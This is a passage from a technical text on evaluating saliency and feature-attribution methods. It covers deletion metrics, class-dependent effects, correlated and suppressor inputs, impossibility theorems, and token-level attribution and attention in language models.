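Deleting many cells at once hides effects that cancel out. Suppose one map highlights two hours, one of which raises a patient's predicted risk by 0.4 while the other lowers it by 0.4. Deleting both leaves the prediction unchanged, so the map scores 0. Another map highlights two hours that each raise the predicted risk by only 0.1, and it scores 0.2. Deleting the hours one at a time and adding the absolute changes gives 0.8 for the first map and 0.2 for the second.

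Jang and colleagues built this idea into a metric called cumulative prediction difference (CPD). The analyst deletes cells in order of absolute score and adds up the change at each step:

CPD = Σₖ ‖F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₊₁)‖₁

where xₖ is the record after k deletions, F gives the probabilities of all classes, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. (With two classes, every change counts twice, so the totals above would be 1.6 and 0.4.) A companion metric, cumulative prediction preservation, deletes the lowest-ranked cells first, and a good map keeps that total small.

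They compared the metrics on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays, using a recurrent network that predicts death in hospital from 48 hours of data on 32 variables. The table gives CPD over 50 deletions (higher is better) and the share of predictions that stayed the same when the team deleted the top 20 per cent of cells at once (lower is better).

| Method | CPD | Predictions unchanged |
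|---|---|---|
| TIMING | 0.366 | 0.975 |
| Integrated gradients, unsigned | 0.342 | 0.974 |
| Extrmask | 0.204 | 0.932 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.142 | 0.974 |
| Dynamask | 0.052 | 0.974 |
| TimeX++ | 0.027 | 0.987 |
| WinIT | 0.020 | 0.989 |
| FIT | 0.015 | 0.991 |
| ContraLSP | 0.013 | 0.921 |

ContraLSP, a learned-mask method, is best on the ordinary test and worst on CPD. Jang and colleagues found that it and Extrmask, another learned-mask method, tend to give zero importance to readings that count against the prediction. Such maps avoid cancellation, which helps them on the ordinary test. In a preliminary run with 10 per cent of cells deleted, ranking cells by their signed integrated-gradients scores instead of the absolute scores cut the share of unchanged predictions from 0.974 to 0.855. That was lower than for any of the three recent methods compared, but the signed ranking's CPD was worse,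 at 0.248.

This test filled deleted cells with zero, which was also the baseline for integrated gradients, and that match may have helped the gradient methods. When the cells were filled with averages instead, the CPD of integrated gradients fell by half, to 0.172. But integrated gradients still beat Extrmask, by 0.243 to 0.154, in a comparison that deleted 10 per cent of the cells and filled them with averages, so the match doesn't explain the whole advantage.

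TIMING, the team's version of integrated gradients, keeps randomly chosen segments at their real values and scales the rest. It chooses new segments at each point on the path. In the MIMIC-III test, it drew 50 segments at a time, each covering 10 to 48 hours of one variable. A cell's score is its value times its average gradient over the points where TIMING scaled that cell.

For the capped memory-cell network with input (4, 0, 1) and a zero baseline, ordinary integrated gradients gave (0.5, 0, 0.5). When TIMING keeps the first value at 4, the output stays at its cap, so the third value scores 0. If this happens half the time, the third value's average score is 0.25, and the same reasoning gives 0.25 for the first value. The scores add up to 0.5 instead of 1, so TIMING loses completeness and the usual check on the approximation that relies on it.

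TIMING's lead over integrated gradients on MIMIC-III is only 0.024, about the size of each score's standard error (0.021), and it shrinks to 0.005 when averages replace the deleted inputs. But on simulated boiler data, TIMING roughly doubled the CPD, from 0.752 to 1.578.

Jang and colleagues warn that a signed method can also inflate CPD by alternating between positive and negative cells. Suppose a patient's logit is 0 and the four top cells contribute +2, +2, −2 and −2. Deleting the two positive cells first takes the logit to −2 and then −4, and the second step changes the probability much less because it is already low. Over all four deletions, the absolute changes in probability add up to 0.96. Alternating the signs keeps the logit between 0 and −2, which raises the total to 1.52. The deletion order should therefore depend only on absolute scores.

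### One class can score well and the other badly

Filling deleted cells with averages makes a sick patient's record look healthier. If the kidney model predicts injury, deleting the abnormal readings should lower the predicted risk. If it predicts no injury, deleting cells may barely change the prediction whichever ones the analyst chooses, and even a perfect map would then score close to zero. Since most hospital patients don't develop kidney injury, a low average score could reflect the mix of patients more than the quality of the map.

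Baer and colleagues found this pattern in the sensor data. As a penalty, they proposed subtracting half the difference between the two classes' scores from the average score. When the classes are the same size, the result is the lower of the two scores. For one network trained on engine noise, feature occlusion had an average degradation score of 0.205 but an adjusted score of −0.001, so one class must have scored about 0.41 and the other about 0.

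Scores could also differ between classes because the saliency method really does explain one class better. The same team investigated this with synthetic data in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* They generated series of random noise, each 150 time steps long, and added a level shift, pulse, wave or trend at a random position. The signal in class 1 was either twice as strong or twice as long as in class 0. Combining the four signal types with the two class differences gave eight datasets. The team tested two network designs and three saliency methods on them: the plain gradient, integrated gradients and feature occlusion.

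On average, the maps located the planted signal better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but the degradation score was higher for class 0 in six. For one network that distinguished strong waves from weak ones, integrated gradients had a degradation score of 0.778 for class 0 and −0.067 for class 1 when deleted inputs were replaced with zeros. Its planted-signal scores were 0.170 for class 0 and 0.262 for class 1. Across datasets and classes, the average rank correlation between the two kinds of score ranged from −0.18 to 0.291, so a map's degradation score was weak evidence of whether it had found the signal.

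The disagreement doesn't show which test is wrong. A network can detect a level shift from its start, and a faithful map would then miss most of the planted stretch. Jang and colleagues make the same point about their simulated data, where Extrmask and ContraLSP were best at finding the planted cells in one task but TIMING had the highest CPD. Still, a hospital team should report deletion scores separately for patients with and without predicted injury, and not treat a high score as proof that the map marks the signs of illness.

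### Optimising a map for the score

If deletion scores measure faithfulness, one can find the most faithful map by searching for the best score. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a second network to do this for image classifiers. The network is trained to maximize the area under an insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. The insertion curve is made by starting from a blank or blurred picture and restoring the highest-ranked pixels first.

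In tests by its developers, Ra-NEM averaged 0.494 over four classifiers, compared with 0.422 for RISE, which hides random parts of the picture, and 0.374 for integrated gradients. It ranked first on three classifiers and fifth on the other. On one classifier, its score was 0.466 when deleted pixels were replaced with zeros and 0.261 when they were blurred, but it scored higher than RISE and integrated gradients in both cases.

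A high score here shows that the optimisation worked, but it isn't independent evidence that deletion scores measure faithfulness, which Møller and colleagues openly assume. An optimiser could in principle score well by exploiting the classifier's odd reactions to damaged pictures. They trained with three kinds of fill, which makes this harder but doesn't rule it out.

Other checks provide stronger evidence because Ra-NEM was not optimised for them. Randomising the classifiers' weights produced maps whose rank correlation with the originals was only 0.051, so the maps do depend on the model. Ra-NEM's maps also changed less than any other method's when small amounts of noise were added to the input. A third check, the share of pixels that must be deleted before the predicted class changes, also favoured Ra-NEM, but it is another deletion test. The experiments included no planted signals and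 no time series.

Even with a perfect optimiser, a single ranking may not be able to describe the model. Suppose that, starting from a blank record, restoring potassium alone raises the predicted risk to 60 per cent, while restoring creatinine or urea alone raises it to 10 per cent. Restoring creatinine and urea together raises it to 90 per cent, but restoring potassium with either of them still gives 60 per cent. Potassium is then the best single variable, but the best pair is creatinine and urea, so no ranking can give both the best single variable and the best pair. Møller and colleagues prove that the best-scoring ranking gives the best set of every size only if each best set contains the smaller ones, and they concede that this is unrealistic for many models.

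An optimised map helps with interpreting other methods' scores. With zeros as the fill value, integrated gradients scored 0.191 on a classifier for which Ra-NEM reached 0.466, so its ranking was far from the best available by this measure. The kidney model's degradation score of 0.25 has no such comparison, so we can't tell whether it is close to the maximum possible for that patient or well below it.

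## What saliency cannot settle when inputs are correlated

The gradient for creatinine at hour 40 measures how the model's output changes when that one value changes slightly and the values at hours 39 and 41 stay fixed. Real readings rarely change this way, because neighbouring values in a sequence are usually correlated. A saliency map may therefore describe how the model would respond to records that no patient produces, and the training data may have had little influence on that response.

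### Two models that agree on every patient

Suppose the level of a drug in the blood halves every hour in every patient in the training data. If x₁ is the level at one hour and x₂ the level an hour later, then x₂ = 0.5x₁. Two risk models could be:

f = x₂

g = 3x₂ − x₁

For a patient whose level falls from 4 to 2, f gives 2 and g gives 6 − 4 = 2. The two functions are equal for every other patient too, because 3 × 0.5x₁ − x₁ = 0.5x₁. But the gradient of f is (0, 1) and the gradient of g is (−1, 3). A doctor would conclude from the first map that the earlier level is irrelevant, and from the second that a higher earlier level lowers the risk.

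Integrated gradients has the same problem. With a zero baseline, it gives (0, 2) for f and (−4, 6) for g, and both add up to 2. Every point on the path is a realistic record, such as a level of 2 followed by 1, but the gradient at each point measures what would happen if one level changed without the other.

The data do determine how the output responds when both levels change together. The records lie on a line, and each gradient is the sum of a part along that line and a part at right angles to it:

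(0, 1) = (0.4, 0.2) + (−0.4, 0.8)

(−1, 3) = (0.4, 0.2) + (−1.4, 2.8)

The part along the line is the same for both models. The other part could be any multiple of (−1, 2) without changing any prediction.

In a linear model, this second part is left over from the random starting weights. The usual training procedure, gradient descent, adds multiples of the inputs to the weights. Every input here is a multiple of (1, 0.5), so training never changes the part of the weights at right angles to (1, 0.5). Weights that start at (0, 0) end at (0.4, 0.2), while weights that start at (0.3, −0.1) end at (0.5, 0), which gives all the credit to the earlier level. A penalty on large weights shrinks the leftover part. Chen and colleagues saw a related benefit in their search for genes, where a similar penalty made the model itself spread credit among correlated genes.

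Exact dependence is common in hospital tables. Software that carries the last blood result forward creates exact copies, and some systems calculate mean arterial pressure from the systolic and diastolic values. Measured values usually depend on each other only approximately. If x₂ typically differs from 0.5x₁ by 0.05, the outputs of f and g typically differ by 0.1, so one of them fits the training data slightly better.

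Retraining a model can change the order in which a saliency map ranks correlated inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when two correlated inputs have equal effects, for any model that ranks one higher there is an equally accurate model that ranks the other higher. In its experiments with SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, the order of two such inputs flipped nearly half the time. Even when their true effects differed by 0.10, the order flipped 47.9% of the time with one version of SHAP and 33.7% with another.

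One response to correlated inputs is to keep only the part of the gradient that lies along the directions in which real data vary. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) tests the idea that a map explains more the better it aligns with these directions. In a DNA table, where the four columns of each row always add up to 1, an analyst can exactly remove the part of the gradient that would change that sum. For patient records, the analyst would have to estimate the directions.

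### Three forecasting models

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* builds similar cases for models that predict the third value of a series from the first two:

- f₁ = βx₂
- f₂ = βx₂ + γx₁
- f₃ = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁)

For f₁ and f₂, x₂ equals δx₁ plus noise. For f₃ there is no noise, so the bracketed term is always zero and f₃ makes the same forecasts as βx₂ alone. By the paper's standard, x₁ has a direct effect only in f₂. The table gives the score of x₁ for each model.

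| Method | f₁ (should be 0) | f₂ (should be above 0) | f₃ (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

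All four gradient methods gave x₁ a nonzero score in f₃. They did separate f₁ from f₂, so ordinary correlation between successive values did not cause errors there. FIT and WinIT made the opposite error, missing the real effect in f₂, and Dynamask barely detected it. Although the paper favors these three methods, a team using them to check whether a model relies on old readings could wrongly conclude that it does not.

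Under the paper's standard, an input counts as having no effect if the other inputs already determine the forecast. When x₂ = δx₁ exactly, either input alone determines the forecast. Applied strictly, the standard would therefore give both inputs a score of zero, even though the forecast depends only on them.

### When the usual pattern breaks

How a model behaves off the data is still a real part of its behaviour. Suppose a patient with failing kidneys clears the drug slowly, so the level falls only from 4 to 3. Then f gives 3 and g gives 9 − 4 = 5. The gradients, (0, 1) for f and (−1, 3) for g, would have revealed this difference in advance, but maps restricted to the data would have been identical. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods* leaves open how its own standard behaves when the data change in this way.

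Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend attributions that change one input independently of the others. They treat a program's input values as causes of its output, however the things those values measure are causally related. In their example, the model is f = x₁, a second input x₂ always equals x₁, and both are equally likely to be 0 or 1. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. Shapley values computed with the correlation intact give each input 0.25, even though the model never uses x₂. Breaking the correlation reduces x₂'s share to zero.

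Chen and colleagues saw the same thing with real data when they predicted five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Attributions that respected the correlations assigned importance to body-mass index, which was not in the model. They point out that this can help reveal a model that relies on a sensitive trait through its correlates. However, the attribution to body-mass index is wrong as a description of what the model computes.

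Hospital teams have strong reason to examine how a model behaves on inputs unlike its training data, since laboratories and treatments change and the sickest patients often have unusual physiology. But the part of a saliency map that reflects this behavior is specific to one trained network and might differ after another training run. Although it can help a team audit its deployed model, it is poor evidence about patients.

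### Suppressor variables

Correlated inputs create a second difficulty even when the best model is unique. Suppose a pressure sensor records a useful signal plus noise from the patient's movements, and a motion sensor records only the movements:

x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

If movement has nothing to do with the outcome, x₂ alone cannot predict the outcome. Yet the best model is x₁ − x₂, which recovers the signal exactly. The motion sensor is a suppressor variable, an input that is unrelated to the target but that a model uses to cancel noise in another input. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes suppression as a form of collider bias, in which two unrelated causes become informative about each other once their joint effect is known. Here the joint effect is the pressure reading, so if the reading is 4 and the movement is 3, the signal must be 1.

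For that patient, the gradient is (1, −1), and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives (4, −3). The motion sensor's score is three times the size of the output. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the weights for a more general case in which the noise in the two inputs is only partly shared. If the noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the best linear model has

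w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

With the variances from their illustration, 0.8 and 0.5, and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is −1.01, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude than the weight of the input that carries the signal.

A deletion test would not expose the problem. Setting the motion reading to zero changes the output from 1 to 4, which shows that the model depends on it. Wilming and colleagues show that deletion and permutation tests generally credit suppressors when the noise is correlated. Shapley values that account for the correlations have the same problem. If the signal and noise are normally distributed with variances of 1 and 9, the motion sensor still gets 0.3 and the other sensor gets 0.7.

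### An error, or a faithful description?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, count such scores as errors. They propose the statistical association property, which requires that any input with a nonzero score be statistically related to the target. The plain gradient, integrated gradients, LRP and SHAP all lack this property. Haufe and colleagues argue that people rely on it when they use attributions to check models against medical knowledge, find new associations or choose treatments. In their medical example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model corrects for age, and a map that highlights age could persuade a doctor that age affects the disease.

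They also question whether a model "uses" a suppressor at all. If the patient moves more, both sensor readings rise by the same amount and x₁ − x₂ stays the same, so the output doesn't depend on movement. A nonzero weight on race or sex could likewise mean that the model is removing that attribute's influence from another input.

By the standard of Janzing and colleagues, the motion sensor's score is correct because changing the sensor's value changes the model's output. A broken motion sensor would ruin the predictions, so an engineer maintaining the system needs to know that the model uses it. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want to list every input a model uses, for example to remove the unused ones, so the disagreement is partly about what a map should show.

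Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate five meanings of "irrelevant". Applied to the motion sensor, they give different verdicts.

| Kind of relevance | Question | Motion sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Does changing this input alone change the output? | Yes |
| Marginal | Is it related to the outcome on its own? | No |
| Conditional | Does it add information once the other inputs are known? | Yes |
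| Risk-based | Would the best possible predictions be worse without it? | Yes |
| Causal | Would changing it change the outcome? | No |

Saliency maps address functional relevance, meaning whether the model's output depends on an input, while the statistical association property concerns marginal relevance, meaning whether the input on its own is associated with the outcome. Raskutti and colleagues warn against comparing methods in a benchmark unless they target the same kind of relevance. On that view, a suppressor benchmark shows that gradients don't measure association with the outcome, but not that they misdescribe the model. But Haufe and colleagues are right that readers routinely take a bright cell to mean that the variable is related to the disease.

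Crediting only inputs that are associated with the target is also too narrow a rule when inputs interact. Suppose the outcome is positive only when two signals have the same sign. Neither signal is related to the outcome on its own, so the rule, taken literally, would exclude both, although together they determine the outcome.

The usual remedy for suppressors, the pattern method, replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. In the sensor example, with a signal variance of 1, this changes the scores from (1, −1) to (1, 0). Pattern-based CAVs apply the same idea to concepts. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends it to nonlinear models by fitting a simple model around one input and computing the covariances over similar training examples. On a noisy version of the two-signal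 problem, this method gives nonzero scores to both inputs that carry signal and zero to the suppressor. It also outperformed other methods on image benchmarks with suppressors. But it needs enough training examples close to the one being explained, which would be hard to find for a table of 2,448 cells.

### The impossibility theorems

Some limits do not depend on correlation. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output, and linear if its scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the two models' scores. The researchers proved that such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, if the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition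 that neural networks easily meet.

Three small models show why. Each takes only creatinine, x, and the patient's value is 2.0. In the formulas, relu stands for a rectifier.

| Model | Score at 2.0, baseline 0 | Output at 2.0 | Output at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.5x | +1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| B: 2x − 3 relu(x − 1) | +1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| C: 3 − 1.5x + 2 relu(x − 1.5) | −2 | 1 | 0.75 |

A doctor wants to know whether a creatinine of 1.5 would have produced a lower predicted risk. It would in model A but not in model B, although both give creatinine a score of +1. It would in model C too, although the score there is negative. By completeness, the score depends only on the outputs at 0 and 2.0, so it does not constrain the model's outputs in between. Any rule that answers the doctor's question from the score alone must give the same answer for A and B, so it will be wrong for one of them. The argument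 extends to many inputs by linearity, because integrated gradients scores each function in a sum of one-input functions separately.

Both conditions matter. If only straight-line models were possible, a score of +1 would determine the slope. The baseline must also lie away from the change in question, because with a baseline of 1.5 the score is exactly the difference the doctor asked about. The plain gradient, which is not complete, gives the right answer for a small enough change, a slope of 0.5 for A and −1 for B. The theorems show that a score cannot guarantee an answer across a whole class of models, but not how often trained networks behave like B.

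Most replies to the theorems have looked for extra assumptions or weaker requirements. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) keeps linearity but drops completeness as too restrictive. The theorems therefore don't apply to its methods, but that alone doesn't make the methods' scores useful.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, extend the negative result to plain gradients. They call an explanation informative if the models that fit it form a less complex set than the models that fit the prediction alone, where a set's complexity is its ability to fit random labels. The gradient for one patient's input rules out many differentiable functions, but the rest can behave in almost any way for other patients.

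The gradient becomes informative if the developer can guarantee that the model has small gradients and low curvature. Suppose the slope at a creatinine of 2.0 is 0.5 and never changes faster than 0.4 per unit. Lowering creatinine by 0.5 should then lower the output by 0.25, with an error of at most 0.4 × 0.5² / 2 = 0.05. It would also help if the developer could guarantee that the same explanation holds for all records close to the patient's.

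Günther and colleagues conclude that without such guarantees, explanations of single predictions reveal nothing tangible about a deep network, and they doubt that current methods could satisfy the European Union's AI Act. The first conclusion is too strong in practice, since DeepLIFT and WinIT found most of the planted spikes in the simulated series described earlier. Trained networks can therefore be more regular than assumed in the theory, but a regulator who needs a guarantee cannot rely on that regularity without testing it.

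### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first. Once it is defined, they argue, running the model repeatedly can work better than a complex attribution method. To learn the effect of a creatinine of 1.5, the analyst enters 1.5 and runs the model again. The outputs are 0.75 for A and 1.5 for B, so the analyst can answer the question that integrated gradients left open.

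The analyst still has to decide which of thousands of possible changes to test, and a saliency map may help narrow them down. When inputs are correlated, the analyst must also specify which other inputs change with the one being tested. In the drug example, halving the dose lowers both levels, from (4, 2) to (2, 1), and both f and g fall from 2 to 1. Slow clearance would raise only the later level, giving (4, 3), and f would rise to 3 and g to 5. A team that tested only the change in dose would miss that the two models give different outputs for patients whose failing kidneys clear the drug slowly.

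## Attributing a language model's output to its input text

A gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in the input, but a word such as "fever" can't change by a small amount the way a creatinine reading can. A language model, however, looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, often thousands long, called its embedding vector. The output varies smoothly with these numbers, so software can compute a gradient for each one. The analyst then has to reduce the thousands of gradients for each token to a single score.

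### One score per token

One common score for a token is the norm (length) of its gradient vector. Another is the dot product of the gradient with the token's embedding, which is gradient times input summed over the embedding's dimensions. Suppose a model scores a patient's risk of infection from the words "no fever" in their notes, and each embedding has two numbers.

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Norm | Dot product |
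|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | (1, 1) | (−3, 2.8) | 4.10 | −0.2 |
| fever | (2, 1) | (1, 0.5) | 1.12 | 2.5 |

The norm ranks "no" first and the dot product ranks "fever" first. The norm is the fastest rate at which the output could change as the embedding moves in any direction, and it has no sign. The dot product estimates how much the token adds to the output compared with a vector of zeros. For "no", its two terms, −3 and 2.8, nearly cancel. But if "high" has the embedding (0, 2), replacing "no" with "high" moves the vector by (−1, 1), and the gradient predicts that the logit will rise by 3 + 2.8 = 5.8. This estimate is crude for such a large change, but it shows that a word can be important even if its dot product is near zero.

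### Shortcuts planted in text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested which score finds the words a classifier relies on. They took film reviews and online comments, inserted made-up tokens into copies of some of them, and let those tokens determine the label. The copies enlarged each dataset by 20 per cent. There were three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single token.** One token gives away the label.
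- **Token in context.** The token counts only if a second special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** The label depends on which of two tokens comes first.

Networks trained on the enlarged data labelled at least 99.7 per cent of new shortcut examples correctly, while networks trained on the original data scored 50 per cent, which is chance. The first group must have used the planted tokens. For long film reviews, the table gives the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, counting the top one for single-token shortcuts and the top two for the other shortcuts. LIME hides random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions.

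| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: pair | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
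| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The gradient norm was the best method for BERT, although other researchers had dismissed it because it has no sign. For the LSTM, it found about half the tokens in the two-token shortcuts. A team would have learned little from testing its method only on single tokens, since every method in the table found nearly all of them in the LSTM. Averaging the gradient's components, as some studies had done, worked badly for BERT, with a precision of 0.34 to 0.46 across all the datasets and shortcuts.

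Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy than the LSTM's, but BERT's first layer may explain more. It subtracts the average from each token's vector and rescales the result to a standard size, so adding a constant to the vector or doubling it changes almost nothing downstream. The gradient's components must therefore average almost exactly zero, and the gradient's dot product with the whole vector must also be close to zero. Scores based on that average or dot product are then largely what remains after positive and negative terms cancel. Integrating gradients along a path from the zero vector has the same problem, because halving the vector also changes almost nothing downstream. This would explain why integrated gradients with a zero baseline matched gradient times input exactly.

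### Baselines made of tokens

A popular baseline is the padding token, which software adds to short texts to make them as long as others in a batch. BERT never learns a meaning for this token, and Enguehard (2023) points out in *Sequential Integrated Gradients* that its vector could happen to lie close to that of a real word. He prefers the mask token, which BERT learned to replace with the missing word during training. However, many models that generate text, such as GPT-2, have no mask token.

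Any path between two tokens also passes through vectors that belong to no word. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, bend the path so that it stays near real words. Enguehard is more concerned that ordinary integrated gradients fades all the words at once. Halfway along the path for "not good", both words are half gone, and the model may respond to the mixture quite differently. His sequential version moves one word at a time from the mask to its real value and leaves the rest of the sentence intact:

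SIGᵢⱼ = (xᵢⱼ − mⱼ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂xᵢⱼ with word i at m + α(xᵢ − m)] dα

Here xᵢⱼ is the jth number in word i's embedding and m is the mask's embedding. Summing over j gives word i's score, which equals the change in output when the mask replaces that word alone. The scores of different words no longer add up to a meaningful total.

On short film reviews, hiding the 20 per cent of words ranked highest by the sequential method changed BERT's prediction by 0.392, compared with 0.345 for ordinary integrated gradients and 0.287 for the bent path. But on long reviews with a related model, RoBERTa, ordinary integrated gradients did better, scoring 0.441 against 0.404 for the sequential method. The test hides words, so it probably favours methods that use the mask as a baseline.

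The sequential method needs a separate path for each word, so it is 25 times slower for a 25-word sentence. Cutting the steps from 250 to 10 removes that disadvantage, and the sequential method still beat the ordinary one, 0.373 to 0.352. Even so, explaining 2,000 long reviews took about five days on one graphics card.

### "Barking" instead of what?

A classifier has a few possible outputs, but a language model chooses the next token from tens of thousands. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) asked GPT-2 to continue "Can you stop the dog from". It predicted "barking", and gradient times input gave the highest score to "from". That score is reasonable because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model chose "barking". Integrated gradients can have the same problem. *Decomposing Representation Space into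 Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) warns that the method's scores concentrate too heavily on the most recent token, though there the scores explain a similarity between internal activations, not a predicted token.

Yin and Neubig address this by explaining the difference between two candidate tokens, as with severe and mild kidney injury earlier. Suppose "from" adds 3.0 to the logit of "barking" and 2.9 to that of "crying", while "dog" adds 1.2 and 0.2. "From" contributes more to the logit of "barking" alone (3.0 against 1.2), but "dog" contributes more to the difference between the two logits (1.0 against 0.1). With gradient times input, the analyst can subtract one map from the other, but with the gradient norm, the analyst must subtract the gradients before taking the norm.

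When a grammatical rule determines the right word, as "teenagers" requires "themselves" in "Many teenagers were helping themselves", contrastive maps generally highlighted the deciding word ("teenagers") more often than ordinary maps did. The gain tended to be larger when the deciding word was further from the word being predicted. The maps helped readers modestly. Ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 preferred, and were right 61.4 per cent of the time without a map, 64.0 per cent with gradient times input and 65.6 per cent with its contrastive version. When GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, even the contrastive map raised their accuracy to only 52.3 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

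An analyst with no rival word in mind can use two methods from *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026), which compute gradients for the whole distribution over next tokens or for the model's uncertainty. In tests that removed tokens, these two methods significantly outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

For a whole answer, the usual target is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

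F = Σₜ log p(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The answer stays fixed while the prompt varies. If removing a sentence from a patient's notes lowers F by 2, the model is e² ≈ 7 times less likely to give the same answer.

### Attention weights are not a saliency map

The attention weights that a transformer uses to mix positions are an incomplete saliency map, because the model multiplies each weight by a vector that also affects the output. If a token has weight 0.8 and its vector would add 0.1 to the logit at full weight, it contributes 0.08, while a token with weight 0.2 whose vector would add 3 contributes 0.6. After the first layer, the vector at each position also contains information from other tokens, so a large weight on "fever" may bring in information from the "no" beside it.

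In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention with other measures of word importance in recurrent text models. The rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged about 0.37 on long film reviews and 0.38 to 0.47 on hospital discharge summaries. They also replaced the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. For one negative review, the model attended mostly to "waste", but a set of weights that favoured "was" gave the same prediction. They concluded that attention did not justify calling either word responsible for the prediction.

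In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but rejected their argument from replaced weights. The network had learned its attention weights together with its other parameters, whereas Jain and Wallace made up new weights for each text without showing that any trained model would produce them. The existence of an alternative explanation also doesn't make the original one false. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that some of the tasks hardly needed attention. Giving every word equal weight lowered the score for telling hockey posts from baseball posts only from 0.942 to 0.934, which helps explain why shuffling the weights does little harm on such tasks.

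They then gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. On discharge summaries, this model scored 0.753 at identifying diabetes, compared with 0.699 when it learned its own weights and 0.404 with equal weights. The LSTM's weights therefore carry information about which words matter for the task. But the simpler model's success is weaker evidence about how the LSTM reached its own predictions, which a faithful explanation must show.

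Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, took a middle position. They changed the weights in trained classifiers and found that attention predicts a word's importance only noisily, and that gradients often predicted a weight's effect better than its size did. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that this debate mostly concerned recurrent classifiers with a single attention mechanism. A transformer has many attention heads in each layer, and Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, describe averaging over them as unreliable. They instead learn how much each head should count by measuring the effects of removing tokens. Their method performs as well as methods that need many removals per explanation, with much less computation. Attention can therefore be useful for attribution once it has been calibrated against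 the model's behaviour.

### Relevance propagation through attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation needs new rules for attention because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4 to give 2. Gradient times input assigns 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the value and 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the weight, for a total of 4, twice the output. Treating the weight as a constant corrects the total, but the map leaves out why the model attended to that position. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives half the relevance to each factor. It also adds rules for the softmax and for the steps that rescale vectors.

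Earlier versions of LRP covered less of the network. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) traced relevance back only as far as the attention heads, because it aimed to score heads rather than words. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations of a 2022 extension skipped the feed-forward blocks between attention layers. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an efficient form of AttnLRP as the input times a modified gradient, so a complete map takes one backward pass. Researchers are still revising the rules, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that they have lacked a proper treatment of token positions.

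### Deletion scores that reward keeping more words

Researchers usually compare these methods by removing words, which has the problems described earlier for deletion tests. A softer version uses each token's score, between 0 and 1, as a probability. The sufficiency test keeps each token with that probability and measures how close the prediction stays to the original. The comprehensiveness test removes each token with that probability and measures how far the prediction moves.

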